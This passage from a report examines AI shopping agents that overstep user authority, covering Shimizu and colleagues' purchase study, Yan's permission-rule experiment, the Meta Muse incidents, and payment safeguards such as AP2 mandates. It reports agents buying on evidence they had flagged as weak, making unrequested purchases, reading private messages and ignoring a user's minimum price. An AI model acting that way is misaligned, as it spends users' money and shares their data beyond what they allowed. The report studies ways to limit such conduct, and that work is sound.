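The annotators also disagreed often. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most on final sales, where two people judging the same case gave the same answer 71% of the time, nearly always "confirm first". On price changes, they agreed 39% of the time.

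### What the models bought

Shimizu and colleagues tried five standing instructions for the agent, ranging from asking if it had any doubt to buying the best match without checking. Under the three more permissive instructions, the models bought 91% to 99% of otherwise favourable items, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the customer's limit. When the price was 20% above the limit, they bought almost nothing.

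The models treated all prices below the limit alike, which may be reasonable in this comparison because the customer could return the items, so a wrong purchase cost about \$8 in postage whatever the price. It would be a mistake in a final sale, where the customer loses everything they paid for an item they can't use. It's safer for customers to assume that an agent will spend right up to the limit they set, even if they meant it only as an emergency ceiling.

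More permissive wording also made the models less careful about evidence. When product information was missing or contradictory, the models held back in every fashion case under the most cautious instruction, but in only 60% of cases under the most permissive. The results for hotels were almost identical. Under the permissive instruction, the models varied widely. Several Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 held back nearly every time, while the smaller "mini" models hardly ever did.

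Each model had to report on the evidence as well as choose an action. In 60% of purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

A customer who tells an agent not to bother checking has arguably authorized it to buy in more cases. Shimizu and colleagues compare all five instructions with the same human judgments, so some of what they count as overreach under the permissive wording may be obedience. But the customer still asked for the best match, and buying shoes with no information about fit is a poor way to find one for someone who has complained about fit more than once.

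The results for final sales are more worrying. The models held back in 92% of fashion cases under the cautious wording but 17% under the permissive wording. For non-refundable hotel rooms, the figures were 81% and 10%. People agreed more about final sales than about any other factor, and final sales also increase the cost of a mistake the most.

When the evidence was weak, low stock made the annotators more cautious but the models more likely to buy. Under the most permissive wording, it raised the models' purchases by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 40 for a single model. If an item is about to sell out, waiting increases the risk of missing it, so the formula favours buying sooner. But sellers can write "low stock" to hurry customers along, which may be why the annotators were wary.

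The models also rarely chose the middle option, asking for confirmation. They did so in 4% of cases, while people chose it in about half, though some of that gap comes from the prompt, which told the models to ask only if it was unavoidable. The models that overreached least tended to refuse purchases that people would have allowed, so choosing a more careful model reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

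### A separate check on the evidence

One remedy was to have a second, cheaper model check each purchase before it went through. This model was given only the customer's main concern and the product information. If the information didn't settle the concern, the agent had to ask for confirmation.

The check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence, across all 16 models and five instructions. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. It interrupted 2% of purchases that had good evidence. Relying on the buying model's own report about the evidence would have caught only 60% of the bad purchases.

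The checker was in the same class as GPT-5-mini, one of the least careful buyers in the study. The most likely explanation is that the checker had an easier job. It answered one narrow question, and nobody had told it to complete a purchase.

The checker's perfect score is partly due to the test's design. Shimizu and colleagues created the weak cases by removing or contradicting the information the checker looked for, and they applied its verdicts to decisions the agents had already made. They also gave the agents a card with labelled fields for returns, price and stock. When five of the models got the evidence cases as long, web-style product pages instead, they were still much more willing to buy on good evidence than on weak evidence, though the difference shrank slightly. Neither test included a seller who makes confident but misleading claims about fit. The check also covers only evidence,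 so it would let through a well-documented coat in a final sale.

### Learning one person's line

Shimizu and colleagues also tried to predict which purchases each annotator would let an agent make automatically, based on that person's own answers. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each factor a weight and turns the total into a probability. One person's model might put a heavy weight on final sales, and another's on price. With 30 to 40 of a person's labels, the median accuracy on cases the model hadn't seen was 0.79, with a range of 0.61 to 0.93 across annotators.

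Much of that accuracy is easy to achieve, because most people usually don't let the agent buy without asking. In a related test, always predicting a person's most common answer was right 68% of the time, compared with 78% to 82% for the two versions of the learned line. The best single combination of model and instruction was right 72% of the time. Picking whichever of 80 combinations looked best for each person did no better, because a few dozen labels were too few to choose reliably among them.

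For a shopper, the share of automatic purchases that would be unauthorised matters more. People had allowed only 63% to 65% of the purchases that the two learned versions would have made automatically, so more than a third would have been unauthorised. Some customers might have wanted the item anyway, even though they wanted to be asked first. A company could raise the probability required before buying, but the agent would then ask more questions. The cost of a wrong purchase would be a sensible basis for deciding how far to raise it.

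A customer could perhaps make thirty or forty example decisions in one sitting, far less time than it would take to build up a record of real orders. But people who answer questions about imaginary purchases aren't spending their own money. The participants in this study had also adopted someone else's shopping history and price limit, so the learned line describes how cautious they were on that person's behalf.

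It is also unclear how stable these lines are. The low agreement among annotators could mean that people want different things, or that many of them would have answered differently a week later. Shimizu and colleagues argue that random answers wouldn't be predictable from a person's other answers. That is a good argument against pure noise, and the models also did better than always predicting the most common answer, which suggests that they learned more than a general tendency toward caution. But nobody labelled the same cases twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement would last.

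A line learned from fashion was no use for hotels, or the other way round. Predictions for the three positions of the line were right 83% to 91% of the time within one kind of purchase, but only 31% to 32% of the time across the two kinds, about what random guessing among three answers would achieve. These figures come from a single annotator, a member of the research team who had labelled all 270 cases, so they are weak evidence about people in general. Until there is more evidence, an agent that has learned how someone buys clothes should start by asking again when it books their hotels.

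### Giving the agent a policy card

For the last remedy, Shimizu and colleagues turned the line learned for each annotator, between buying automatically and asking first, into a short policy card. A card might include a rule to confirm first if the item is non-returnable, or to buy automatically if the evidence is good. They added the card to the agent's instructions and counted how often the agent still bought when the person had not allowed automatic purchase.

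With a card, every model made fewer of the purchases that the card's owner would have stopped. The models made 39% to 87% of these purchases without a card and 11% to 48% with one, an average drop of 35 percentage points. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the lowest rate with a card, at 11%. Qwen3-Next-80B improved from 87% but still made 48% of them.

Part of the improvement came from the agents asking more often. They asked for confirmation in 32% of cases, up from 4% and closer to the 50% that people chose. But they also failed to make 36% of the purchases that people would have allowed, up from 15%.

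Shimizu and colleagues made the cards from the same cases they used in the test, so the results show how well models follow a policy but give little evidence of how well the policy would handle new purchases. Some of the remaining errors aren't disobedience, because a card reduces each factor to a line or two, and a model could follow it exactly and still misjudge a case in which the evidence is good but the sale is final.

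## Do rules set in advance keep an agent within bounds?

A policy card is only advice, because nothing forces the model to follow it. Software between an agent and the outside world can enforce a rule by blocking any action the rule forbids. Programmers already have such controls in tools like Claude Code, which lets them allow, deny or require approval for particular commands and folders. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version for people who don't write software and found that it let through more overreach than asking the user about every action.

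### Allow, ask or never

An agent acts through tools, which are single operations that a service offers it, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Few people could write a rule for every tool, because the names are technical and an agent can discover new tools partway through a task. Yan's system therefore has users set rules about consequences. They choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of a few, such as spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, or looking at private data.

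When the agent connects to a service, a language model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs, then labels the tool with its likely consequences. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the software looks up the labels and applies the strictest matching rule. For example, a tool that emails bank statements to an accountant both reads private data and sends information. If the user has chosen "allow" for sending but "never" for private data, the software blocks the tool. If no rule matches, or the model's labels are uncertain, the software prompts the user to decide.

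"Allow" and "never" settle a decision before the agent starts work. "Ask" postpones it until the agent wants to act.

### Yan's experiment

In August 2026, Yan recruited US residents online, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 of them. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same scripted day. The assistant sorted out an inbox in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. The session, including questions before and afterwards, took about 11 minutes on average.

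The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a \$35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including \$12 travel insurance and a \$25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

Yan compared three designs:

- **Approval of every action.** The 34 participants in this group allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** A language model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven overreach actions. This group had 44 participants.
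- **User-written rules.** The 35 participants in this group each set four rules before the day began. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

| Average result | Approval of every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
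| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan estimated that rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). That means about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through under rules. Rules also blocked 14.5 points less than model review after adjustment. Participants let most of the necessary actions through in all three designs, so approval of every action and model review didn't block more overreach just by blocking more of everything.

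The rules reduced requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. The saving would probably grow over a longer period, as Yan expects, because people write the rules only once.

### Most people chose "ask"

Participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Participants therefore spent most of the day doing the same job as the people who approved every action, but they refused less often. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

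The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy \$12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a \$25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
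| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All requests about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of this gap comes from who received the requests. Anyone who chose "never" for private data got no requests about it, so the last column is missing refusals from people who were probably the most cautious. But this can explain only a small part of the gap. If the people who wrote rules had approved overreach at the same rate as those who were asked about every action, they would have allowed about 99 of their 245 overreach actions, or 40%. Assuming they would have refused all 31 actions that their "never" rules blocked, leaving those out raises the rate only to 46%.

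The number of requests doesn't explain the gap either. People who approved every action received the most requests and refused the largest share of overreach. People who set rules and people who used model review received almost the same number of requests, yet their approval rates differed by about 20 points. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already done the careful part, but Yan's data can't confirm this.

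Approving an unrequested action can be reasonable. Some travellers want insurance, and nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport. But even excluding the airport call, people with rules approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% for people who were asked to approve every action.

Some participants also went against their own earlier answers. Before the task, Yan asked everyone whether an assistant should do various things on its own, such as buying "an optional add-on or pass you didn't ask for". People in the rules group later received requests about 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said an assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons, since \$12 for insurance can look more sensible than an unspecified add-on. But their rules didn't prevent these approvals, because they had chosen "ask".

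Participants reported high levels of control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. A company that tested these designs by asking customers whether they felt in control would therefore have missed that the designs differed in how well they kept the agent within bounds.

These results also give a rough value for $d$, the share of unwanted purchases that users catch when an agent asks. For the lounge pass, $d$ was about 0.68 when people approved every action and 0.39 when they had written rules. If a question costs \$2 and the pass is non-refundable, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the user doesn't want the pass is above 12% for people who approve every action and above 21% for people with written rules. The true values of $d$ are probably higher, because some of the people who approved the pass may have wanted it.

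### How far to trust the result

The participants had no money or privacy at stake. They might have read the requests more carefully if their own bank accounts had been at risk, but people who use an agent every day might read them less carefully.

Assignment wasn't fully random, either. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was too small. The gap between rules and approval of every action was already 25 points in the original random sample, though only 16 people in it had rules, so the later recruits didn't create the result.

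The evidence for a difference between rules and model review is weaker. Making several comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so Yan also applied a stricter test that corrects for this. After the correction, the difference between rules and approval of every action remained significant (p = 0.009), but the difference between rules and model review did not (p = 0.068).

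The three designs also differed in several ways at once, including when people made decisions and how many actions each decision covered, so the experiment can't show that writing rules makes people less careful. But it is good evidence against the more modest assumption that four broad rules will protect people better than asking them each time.

### Where a firmer rule would have helped

Both of the assistant's attempts to read private data were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any necessary action. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. If all of them had chosen it and answered every other request as they did, the rules would have blocked about 54% of overreach, about the same as model review. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, and many may have wanted to let the assistant read their messages when that would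 be useful.

Spending was harder to control with a single rule. "Never" would have blocked the airport ride the user needed, while "allow" would have let the assistant buy the insurance and the lounge pass. A price limit high enough for the ride would also have allowed either unwanted purchase, because each cost less. The user needed a rule about purpose, such as one that let the assistant pay only for transport to the airport.

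Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. The software could propose these rules from patterns in the user's approvals. For instance, if someone keeps approving messages to the same person, it could offer to allow those messages while still requiring approval for new recipients. The user would have to confirm each new rule.

That would reduce the effort of writing rules, but it relies on approvals reflecting what people want. Software that learned from the approvals in this experiment might have offered many participants a rule allowing lounge passes. It would be safer to start with repeated approvals of actions the user had requested.

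Yan also recommends showing people examples of the requests they would receive, and an estimate of how many, before they choose "ask". That seems sensible, since "ask" can look like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never", but these participants allowed two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

### When the software mislabels a tool

In the experiment, Yan checked every action's label in advance. A real product would have to label tools automatically, which Yan tested separately.

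The test drew on 538 tools from 36 sets of software that connect agents to outside services. Three people labelled 120 of the tools, many of them ambiguous or capable of serious harm. Yan used 20 of these to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model correctly identified the main action for 90% of the test tools, but the full set of action labels for only 69%.

Yan then simulated "never" rules for each kind of action. The software failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have left alone. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the misses to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools interrupted to 7%. Asking didn't help more because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level at which the software would ask.

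The miss rate might be lower for everyday tools, since Yan chose difficult ones. But the software stores each label and reuses it. If the model fails to notice, for example, that a tool deletes files, the agent can use that tool repeatedly despite a "never" rule for deletion. Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security barrier on its own.

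The consequences of granting a permission are still worth labelling, as the case of Meta's AI agent Muse shows. Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she hadn't given it access to other apps, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*, a Russian-language account of a Reuters investigation published in November 2026. Reuters reproduced the problem with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On Android phones, Muse could read the messages through a permission to view notifications, which it had obtained during setup.

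A Meta spokesman called Reuters' examples isolated cases and said that many of the problems employees described were AI hallucinations that the company had since fixed. That wouldn't explain the Signal messages, which Reuters showed Muse could read. Someone willing to let an agent see notifications might well refuse to let it read private messages, but here permission to see notifications also gave the agent access to the messages. A rule about private data would make the choice clearer, provided the software treated notifications as a possible source of such data.

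Even a correct label describes only what a tool can do in general. Yan's software doesn't check what the agent enters into the tool each time, so it treats a thank-you message and a message agreeing to sell a car as the same kind of action.

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. One was for a computer keyboard, priced at CA\$15 according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup for that evening. Robb knew nothing about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press report.

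The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent an apology in Robb's name and offered to try again another day.

Robb said at first that he hadn't approved the arrangement. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, contacted him to investigate. Singleton said that in earlier reports of this kind, Meta had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had turned up (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

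Robb then went through the records with Meta. Muse had offered him a choice between one-off and lasting permission to send messages to Marketplace buyers, and he had chosen "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report. That permission covered a reply template containing the pickup address, which Robb had provided himself. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

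Singleton later said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb said Meta planned to make the permission request clearer.

Both sides have a point. Robb had given Muse lasting permission to send messages, and it arranged the sale by sending them. But he thought he was letting it answer questions, and the words "Allow Always" did not indicate that answering could include agreeing to a sale.

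Muse's other safeguards weren't much use here. Muse requires approval for every purchase, but Robb was selling. If his permission covered the template, as he learned from the records, Sentinel would have had no reason to stop the address from going out. Meta promises in *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) that "Each yes covers only what you approved", but this helps only if the customer and the company agree on what the customer approved.

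### A task and the commitments within it

When Robb let Muse answer buyers, he gave it permission for a task. Within that task, Muse made several commitments, meaning steps that bind the user or give away something they can't get back. It accepted the offer, which committed Robb to a price, and arranged the pickup, which committed him to being at home that evening. Giving out his address may have mattered most, because he could still cancel the sale but couldn't take back the address. Telling a buyer that the keyboard was still available would have committed him to very little.

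A rule that covered only payments would not have applied to this sale or to Heyneman's Davos sponsorship. An "ask" rule for sending messages would have covered both, but the user would also have had to approve every routine reply, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent write them.

A better rule for a seller might let the agent answer questions freely but require approval before it accepts an offer, shares an address or arranges a meeting. Muse could have asked Robb to approve the price, pickup time and address in a single request, and he could have seen that he would be out. Yan's experiment is a reason not to expect too much from such requests, but Robb would at least have known what he was agreeing to.

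Robb afterwards gave Muse a similar rule, telling it to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it replied that it would. But the rule was an instruction in a chat, so it depends on the model following it. Muse had already failed to follow another of his instructions when it appeared to suggest that he would accept \$100 less than his minimum for a different item. The Los Angeles Times reported that Meta acknowledged this error.

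With the keyboard, Robb had granted a broader permission than he realised, and a clearer permission screen might have prevented the problem. With the other item, clearer wording wouldn't have helped, because he had already set a clear limit and the agent ignored it. He needed software that blocked the offer. Kasbah's selling agents had that protection in 1996, because the lowest price was part of the formula that produced their offers.

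Commitments in ordinary language are harder to enforce than a limit on money, such as a minimum price, which software can check by comparing two numbers. "Come by at eight" arranges a meeting, while "I'm usually home by eight" might only answer a question. Software would have to read each message to tell them apart, and it would sometimes get them wrong, just as Yan's software mislabelled tools. Yan suggests that future versions examine the contents of each action as well as the tool, which would partly address this.

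## How can a payment system enforce the limits a user sets?

In a British trial reported in November 2026, a Papa John's AI agent paid for nine mini margherita pizzas straight from a customer's bank account. The customer described the occasion and the group's dietary requirements, and the group confirmed the order the agent suggested, according to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*. The agent then paid through TrueLayer, a company that connects retailers to banks, without a card or a bank password.

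The customer had already agreed per-transaction and monthly spending limits with their bank, Lloyds. According to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* (2026), the bank checks every payment the agent starts and declines any that exceeds a limit. The customer can cancel the permission at any time through the retailer or the banking app.

The bank itself compares the payment with the cap, so its limit, unlike the minimum price that Matt Robb gave Muse, doesn't depend on a model following it. The result is the same whether the agent misunderstood the customer, added up the order wrongly or obeyed text that an attacker had hidden in a web page (known as prompt injection).

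But the bank sees only the payee and the amount, so it can't tell whether the agent ordered the right toppings. With caps of £30 per payment and £100 per month, the agent could place three wrong orders at £30 and another at £10 before the bank blocked further payments that month.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, hosted the trial in its sandbox, where companies can test new products with its support. Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) reports that this was the first time an AI agent used Lloyds' variable recurring payments, which let a provider take repeated payments of different amounts under one permission. These payments could also support purchases made when no person is present, but in this trial people were present and checked the food. The trial also didn't test how well the bank refuses payments outside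 the limits, because it involved a single order within them.

### What the user signs under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that lets a user limit what an agent buys as well as how much it spends. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, and within what limits. A checkout mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. A closed mandate of either type authorises one exact purchase, while an open one sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

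Each digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key produces for a particular document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code is genuine and the document unchanged. Closed mandates also contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short value that changes if anyone alters the items or the price.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model as a potential attacker because it assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. Ordinary code must therefore do all the checking. The user also approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, such as a wallet app, a banking app, or a separate part of the agent's own app.

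When the user is present, they approve a closed checkout:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the items and the price.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the details, authenticates them, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
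4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the current cart, then starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to that checkout. The processor and the merchant then issue signed receipts.

If the merchant raises the price after step 3, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails. But the signature can't show that the user read the screen, and many of Yan's participants approved purchases they had never requested.

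AP2 also allows the trusted surface to sign with a key that belongs to the agent's provider instead of the user's own, if the merchant and the payment companies trust that provider to obtain consent. This is simpler to set up, but if a customer later denies approving a purchase, the evidence against them comes from the company whose agent made the purchase.

### When the user has left

For a human-not-present purchase, the user signs limits in advance and the agent signs the final purchase:

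1. The agent drafts open checkout and payment mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who authenticates and approves them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs a checkout.
3. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. These refer to both the open mandates and the merchant's checkout.
4. The credential provider, and the card network if it is involved, check the signatures on the payment mandates and compare the payment with the user's limits. The provider then issues a token.
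5. The merchant checks the signatures on the checkout mandates and compares the items with the user's limits.
6. The payment processor checks the payment mandates and their links to the checkout.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. If a company's software doesn't recognise one of a mandate's limits, it must refuse the purchase, but it can ask for the user to return and approve the exact checkout. A merchant can also ask for this approval if it isn't sure what the user wants.

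Older articles about AP2 use names from its first version, which had an intent mandate for the conditions of a human-not-present purchase and a cart mandate for the user's approval of a specific cart. The open checkout mandate has replaced the intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate has replaced the cart mandate. The payment mandate has kept its name, but its role has grown. It originally showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. It now authorises the payment and can include its own limits.

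### Two concert tickets for €120

Suppose a user asks for "two concert tickets, at most €120 in total, from these sellers, by Friday". The agent could translate the request like this:

| Part of the request | Limit in the open mandates | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets for this concert | A list of acceptable item codes, with a quantity of two | Merchant |
| At most €120 in total | A maximum of 12,000 cents, in euros | Credential provider |
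| From these sellers | A list of allowed sellers in both mandates | Merchant and credential provider |
| By Friday | A latest payment date, and an expiry time on both mandates | Merchant and credential provider |

The agent then finds several offers. Unless the table gives another day or seller, each comes from a listed seller on Thursday.

| Offer | Result |
|---|---|
| Two balcony seats at €55 each, plus €8 in fees | Passes, at €118 |
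| The same seats with €12 in fees | Fails, at €122 |
| Two seats at €50 each from an unlisted seller | Fails |
| One seat at €60 | Fails, because the quantity must be two |
| Two seats at €50 each, plus €10 cancellation cover | Fails, because the cover isn't on the list of items |
| Two seats at €55 each, on Saturday | Fails, because the mandates have expired |
| Two restricted-view seats at €55 each, with the same item code as other balcony seats | Passes |
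| Two non-refundable seats in different rows, at €55 each | Passes |

The cancellation cover fails the check, even though the total is only €110, because everything in the cart must match the user's list. The same check would have stopped the travel insurance in Yan's experiment. A seller could still get around it by including the cover in the ticket price.

If the seller's catalogue gives restricted-view seats their own code, the user can exclude them, provided they notice the code in the list that the agent drafted. If all balcony seats share a code, the software can't tell which ones have a restricted view. The seller could ask the user to confirm, but has little reason to when the purchase meets every limit.

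In a similar example from AP2's documentation, a user wants two tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than \$1,000. None of AP2's standard limits covers distance from a stage. The agent could list the codes for the front sections, but if the tickets aren't on sale yet, the seller may not have created those codes. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but a purchase that used one would fail at any seller whose software didn't support it.

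The "by Friday" limit could also fail to do what the user intended. It controls when the agent pays, so it wouldn't help a user who meant that the concert had to take place or the tickets had to arrive by then.

Only the merchant has to check that the items match what the user allowed, and the merchant profits from the sale. A dishonest merchant could skip the check, and the credential provider wouldn't necessarily notice, because the payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout rather than the list of items. A mismatch might be discovered only in a dispute. The price limit is safer because the credential provider also checks it and is usually a separate company.

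The agent might also find two good offers and accept both, spending €236 when the limit is €120. Each purchase would look valid to its seller. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection, and requires a part of the agent other than the language model to enforce this. But the credential provider, the network and the payment processor may refuse overlapping purchases and are not required to.

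A stricter mandate can limit the number of payments and set a total budget. The software that checks a budget has to remember earlier payments. If the agent has already spent $a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}$, a new payment $a_n$ passes only if

$$a_1 + \cdots + a_{n-1} + a_n \le B,$$

where $B$ is the budget. After buying the first pair of tickets for €118, the agent would have €2 left.

Even this simple check needs more precise rules. AP2 specifies that payment amounts are in cents, but it doesn't state the unit for budgets, and its example budget is "1000.00". If one company wrote 12000 to mean €120 and another read the figure as euros, the agent could spend €12,000.

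### One-time cards and Verifiable Intent

A simpler limit is a one-time card, like those that Stripe issues for Muse. A token can do the same job without a card number. The developer guide *agentic checkout* describes a design in which the agent asks a digital wallet to pay. The wallet gets the cart directly from the merchant, rather than relying on the agent's description, and checks the items, price and seller against the user's rules. It then creates a short-lived token for that merchant and that exact total. If the seller later tried to add €5 to the price of the tickets, the payment would fail.

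These cards and tokens are so restrictive because the agent has already chosen the item. They prevent a merchant from charging more or a thief from reusing the number, but they don't help to choose the right seats, which has to be done by the user or an earlier set of rules.

Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 to give shoppers, merchants and banks a shared record of what the user authorised. It uses a chain of signatures much like AP2's. A credential that lasts about a year links the user to a payment card. The user then signs limits, which last between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent will act alone. When the agent buys something, it signs one record for the card network and another for the merchant, each valid for about five minutes.

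According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, while brand, colour and size only provide context. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) mentions buying "a specific item in the right size" as a task for a shopping agent. Unless the seller gives each size its own item code and the user's limits include the right one, the agent could buy shoes that don't fit and still produce a valid chain of signatures.

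| Type of limit | Who can refuse the purchase | What it restricts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank permission in the pizza trial | Bank | Amount per payment and per month | Until the customer cancels it |
| One-time card or token | Card issuer or payment company | One purchase; a token can fix the merchant and exact total | One purchase or a short period |
| AP2 open mandates | Credential provider, network and merchant | Amount, payee, payment date, items and quantity | Until the mandates expire |
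| Verifiable Intent when the agent acts alone | Network and merchant | Amount, merchant and listed items | 24 hours to 30 days |

The bank permission is the easiest to understand and suits repeated small orders. For the concert tickets, the AP2 mandates are more useful because they can restrict what the agent buys. They also give the user more to check before signing.

### Choices within the budget

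An agent can stay within a user's budget and still make choices the user never approved. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under \$3,000. The agent could choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges without asking again. The site adds that there is often no record of which choices the shopper allowed and which the agent made alone.

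AP2 addresses part of this objection. If the user has listed the acceptable items, the insurance purchase fails unless insurance is on the list. A total budget still applies when a purchase is split into several charges. Comparing the open mandate, which records what the user allowed, with the closed mandate, which records what the agent chose, shows which decisions the agent made by itself.

But acceptable items are much harder to list for a holiday than for a concert. The user wants the agent to find flights and hotels they haven't seen, so a detailed list would defeat the purpose. A looser mandate with only a budget and some approved companies would allow nearly all the choices in the example.

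The non-refundable fare should be easier to handle. In AP2's sample purchase, the merchant signs its returns policy along with the price, but none of the standard limits refers to that policy. A limit requiring confirmation for non-refundable purchases would match what Shimizu and colleagues' annotators usually wanted. Software could enforce it if merchants described their returns policies in a standard form.

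### Linking the charge to the task

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than \$30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The agent provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer of the order and the payment service of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the user's task. The retailer can't see the new instruction and may have relied on access the user granted weeks earlier.

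A merchant that followed AP2 would refuse this order because the user hadn't signed a mandate for it. If a purchase did go through, the checkout hash would link the merchant's record to the payment. This is a good reply to much of Luitel's objection, but only if the agent has to use AP2. An agent with access to the user's shopping account and a saved card could use the ordinary checkout instead, and the merchant might assume the user was shopping and never ask for a mandate. The limit is effective only if the user or the agent's provider removes the other ways to pay.

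AP2 also doesn't specify how an agent should turn a request into limits. Suppose an agent turned "find a shirt for less than \$30, but do not buy it" into a mandate to buy one for less than \$30, and the user approved it without noticing the error. Every signature would be valid, and the purchase would be within the mandate's limits.

Luitel's proposal would at least make such an error traceable. The agent provider would keep the user's original request and show the user the limits it had derived. It would also give the task a random reference number, which the retailer and payment service would store with their records. An investigator could then compare the request with the limits and the charge. The retailer would also have to check the limits before accepting the order.

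Companies could use shared reference numbers to connect a person's activity across services. To protect privacy, Luitel wants each number to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task. Records also have to be kept until somebody needs them, but AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep them, how a user can retrieve them, or who bears the loss.

In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the companies involved. A user could therefore be unable to match an agent provider's log to a charge, even if the log is perfect.

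### The Legal Context Protocol

Under the Legal Context Protocol, a seller publishes a link to its terms at a standard web address, where agents can find them. The parties can also store a hash of the terms with the payment, so that neither can later substitute a different version. The American Arbitration Association launched the protocol in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. Google and IBM were among the founding contributors, according to the association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

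PYMNTS reports that the Legal Context Protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. But the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail that doesn't block deals or sit in the payment path.

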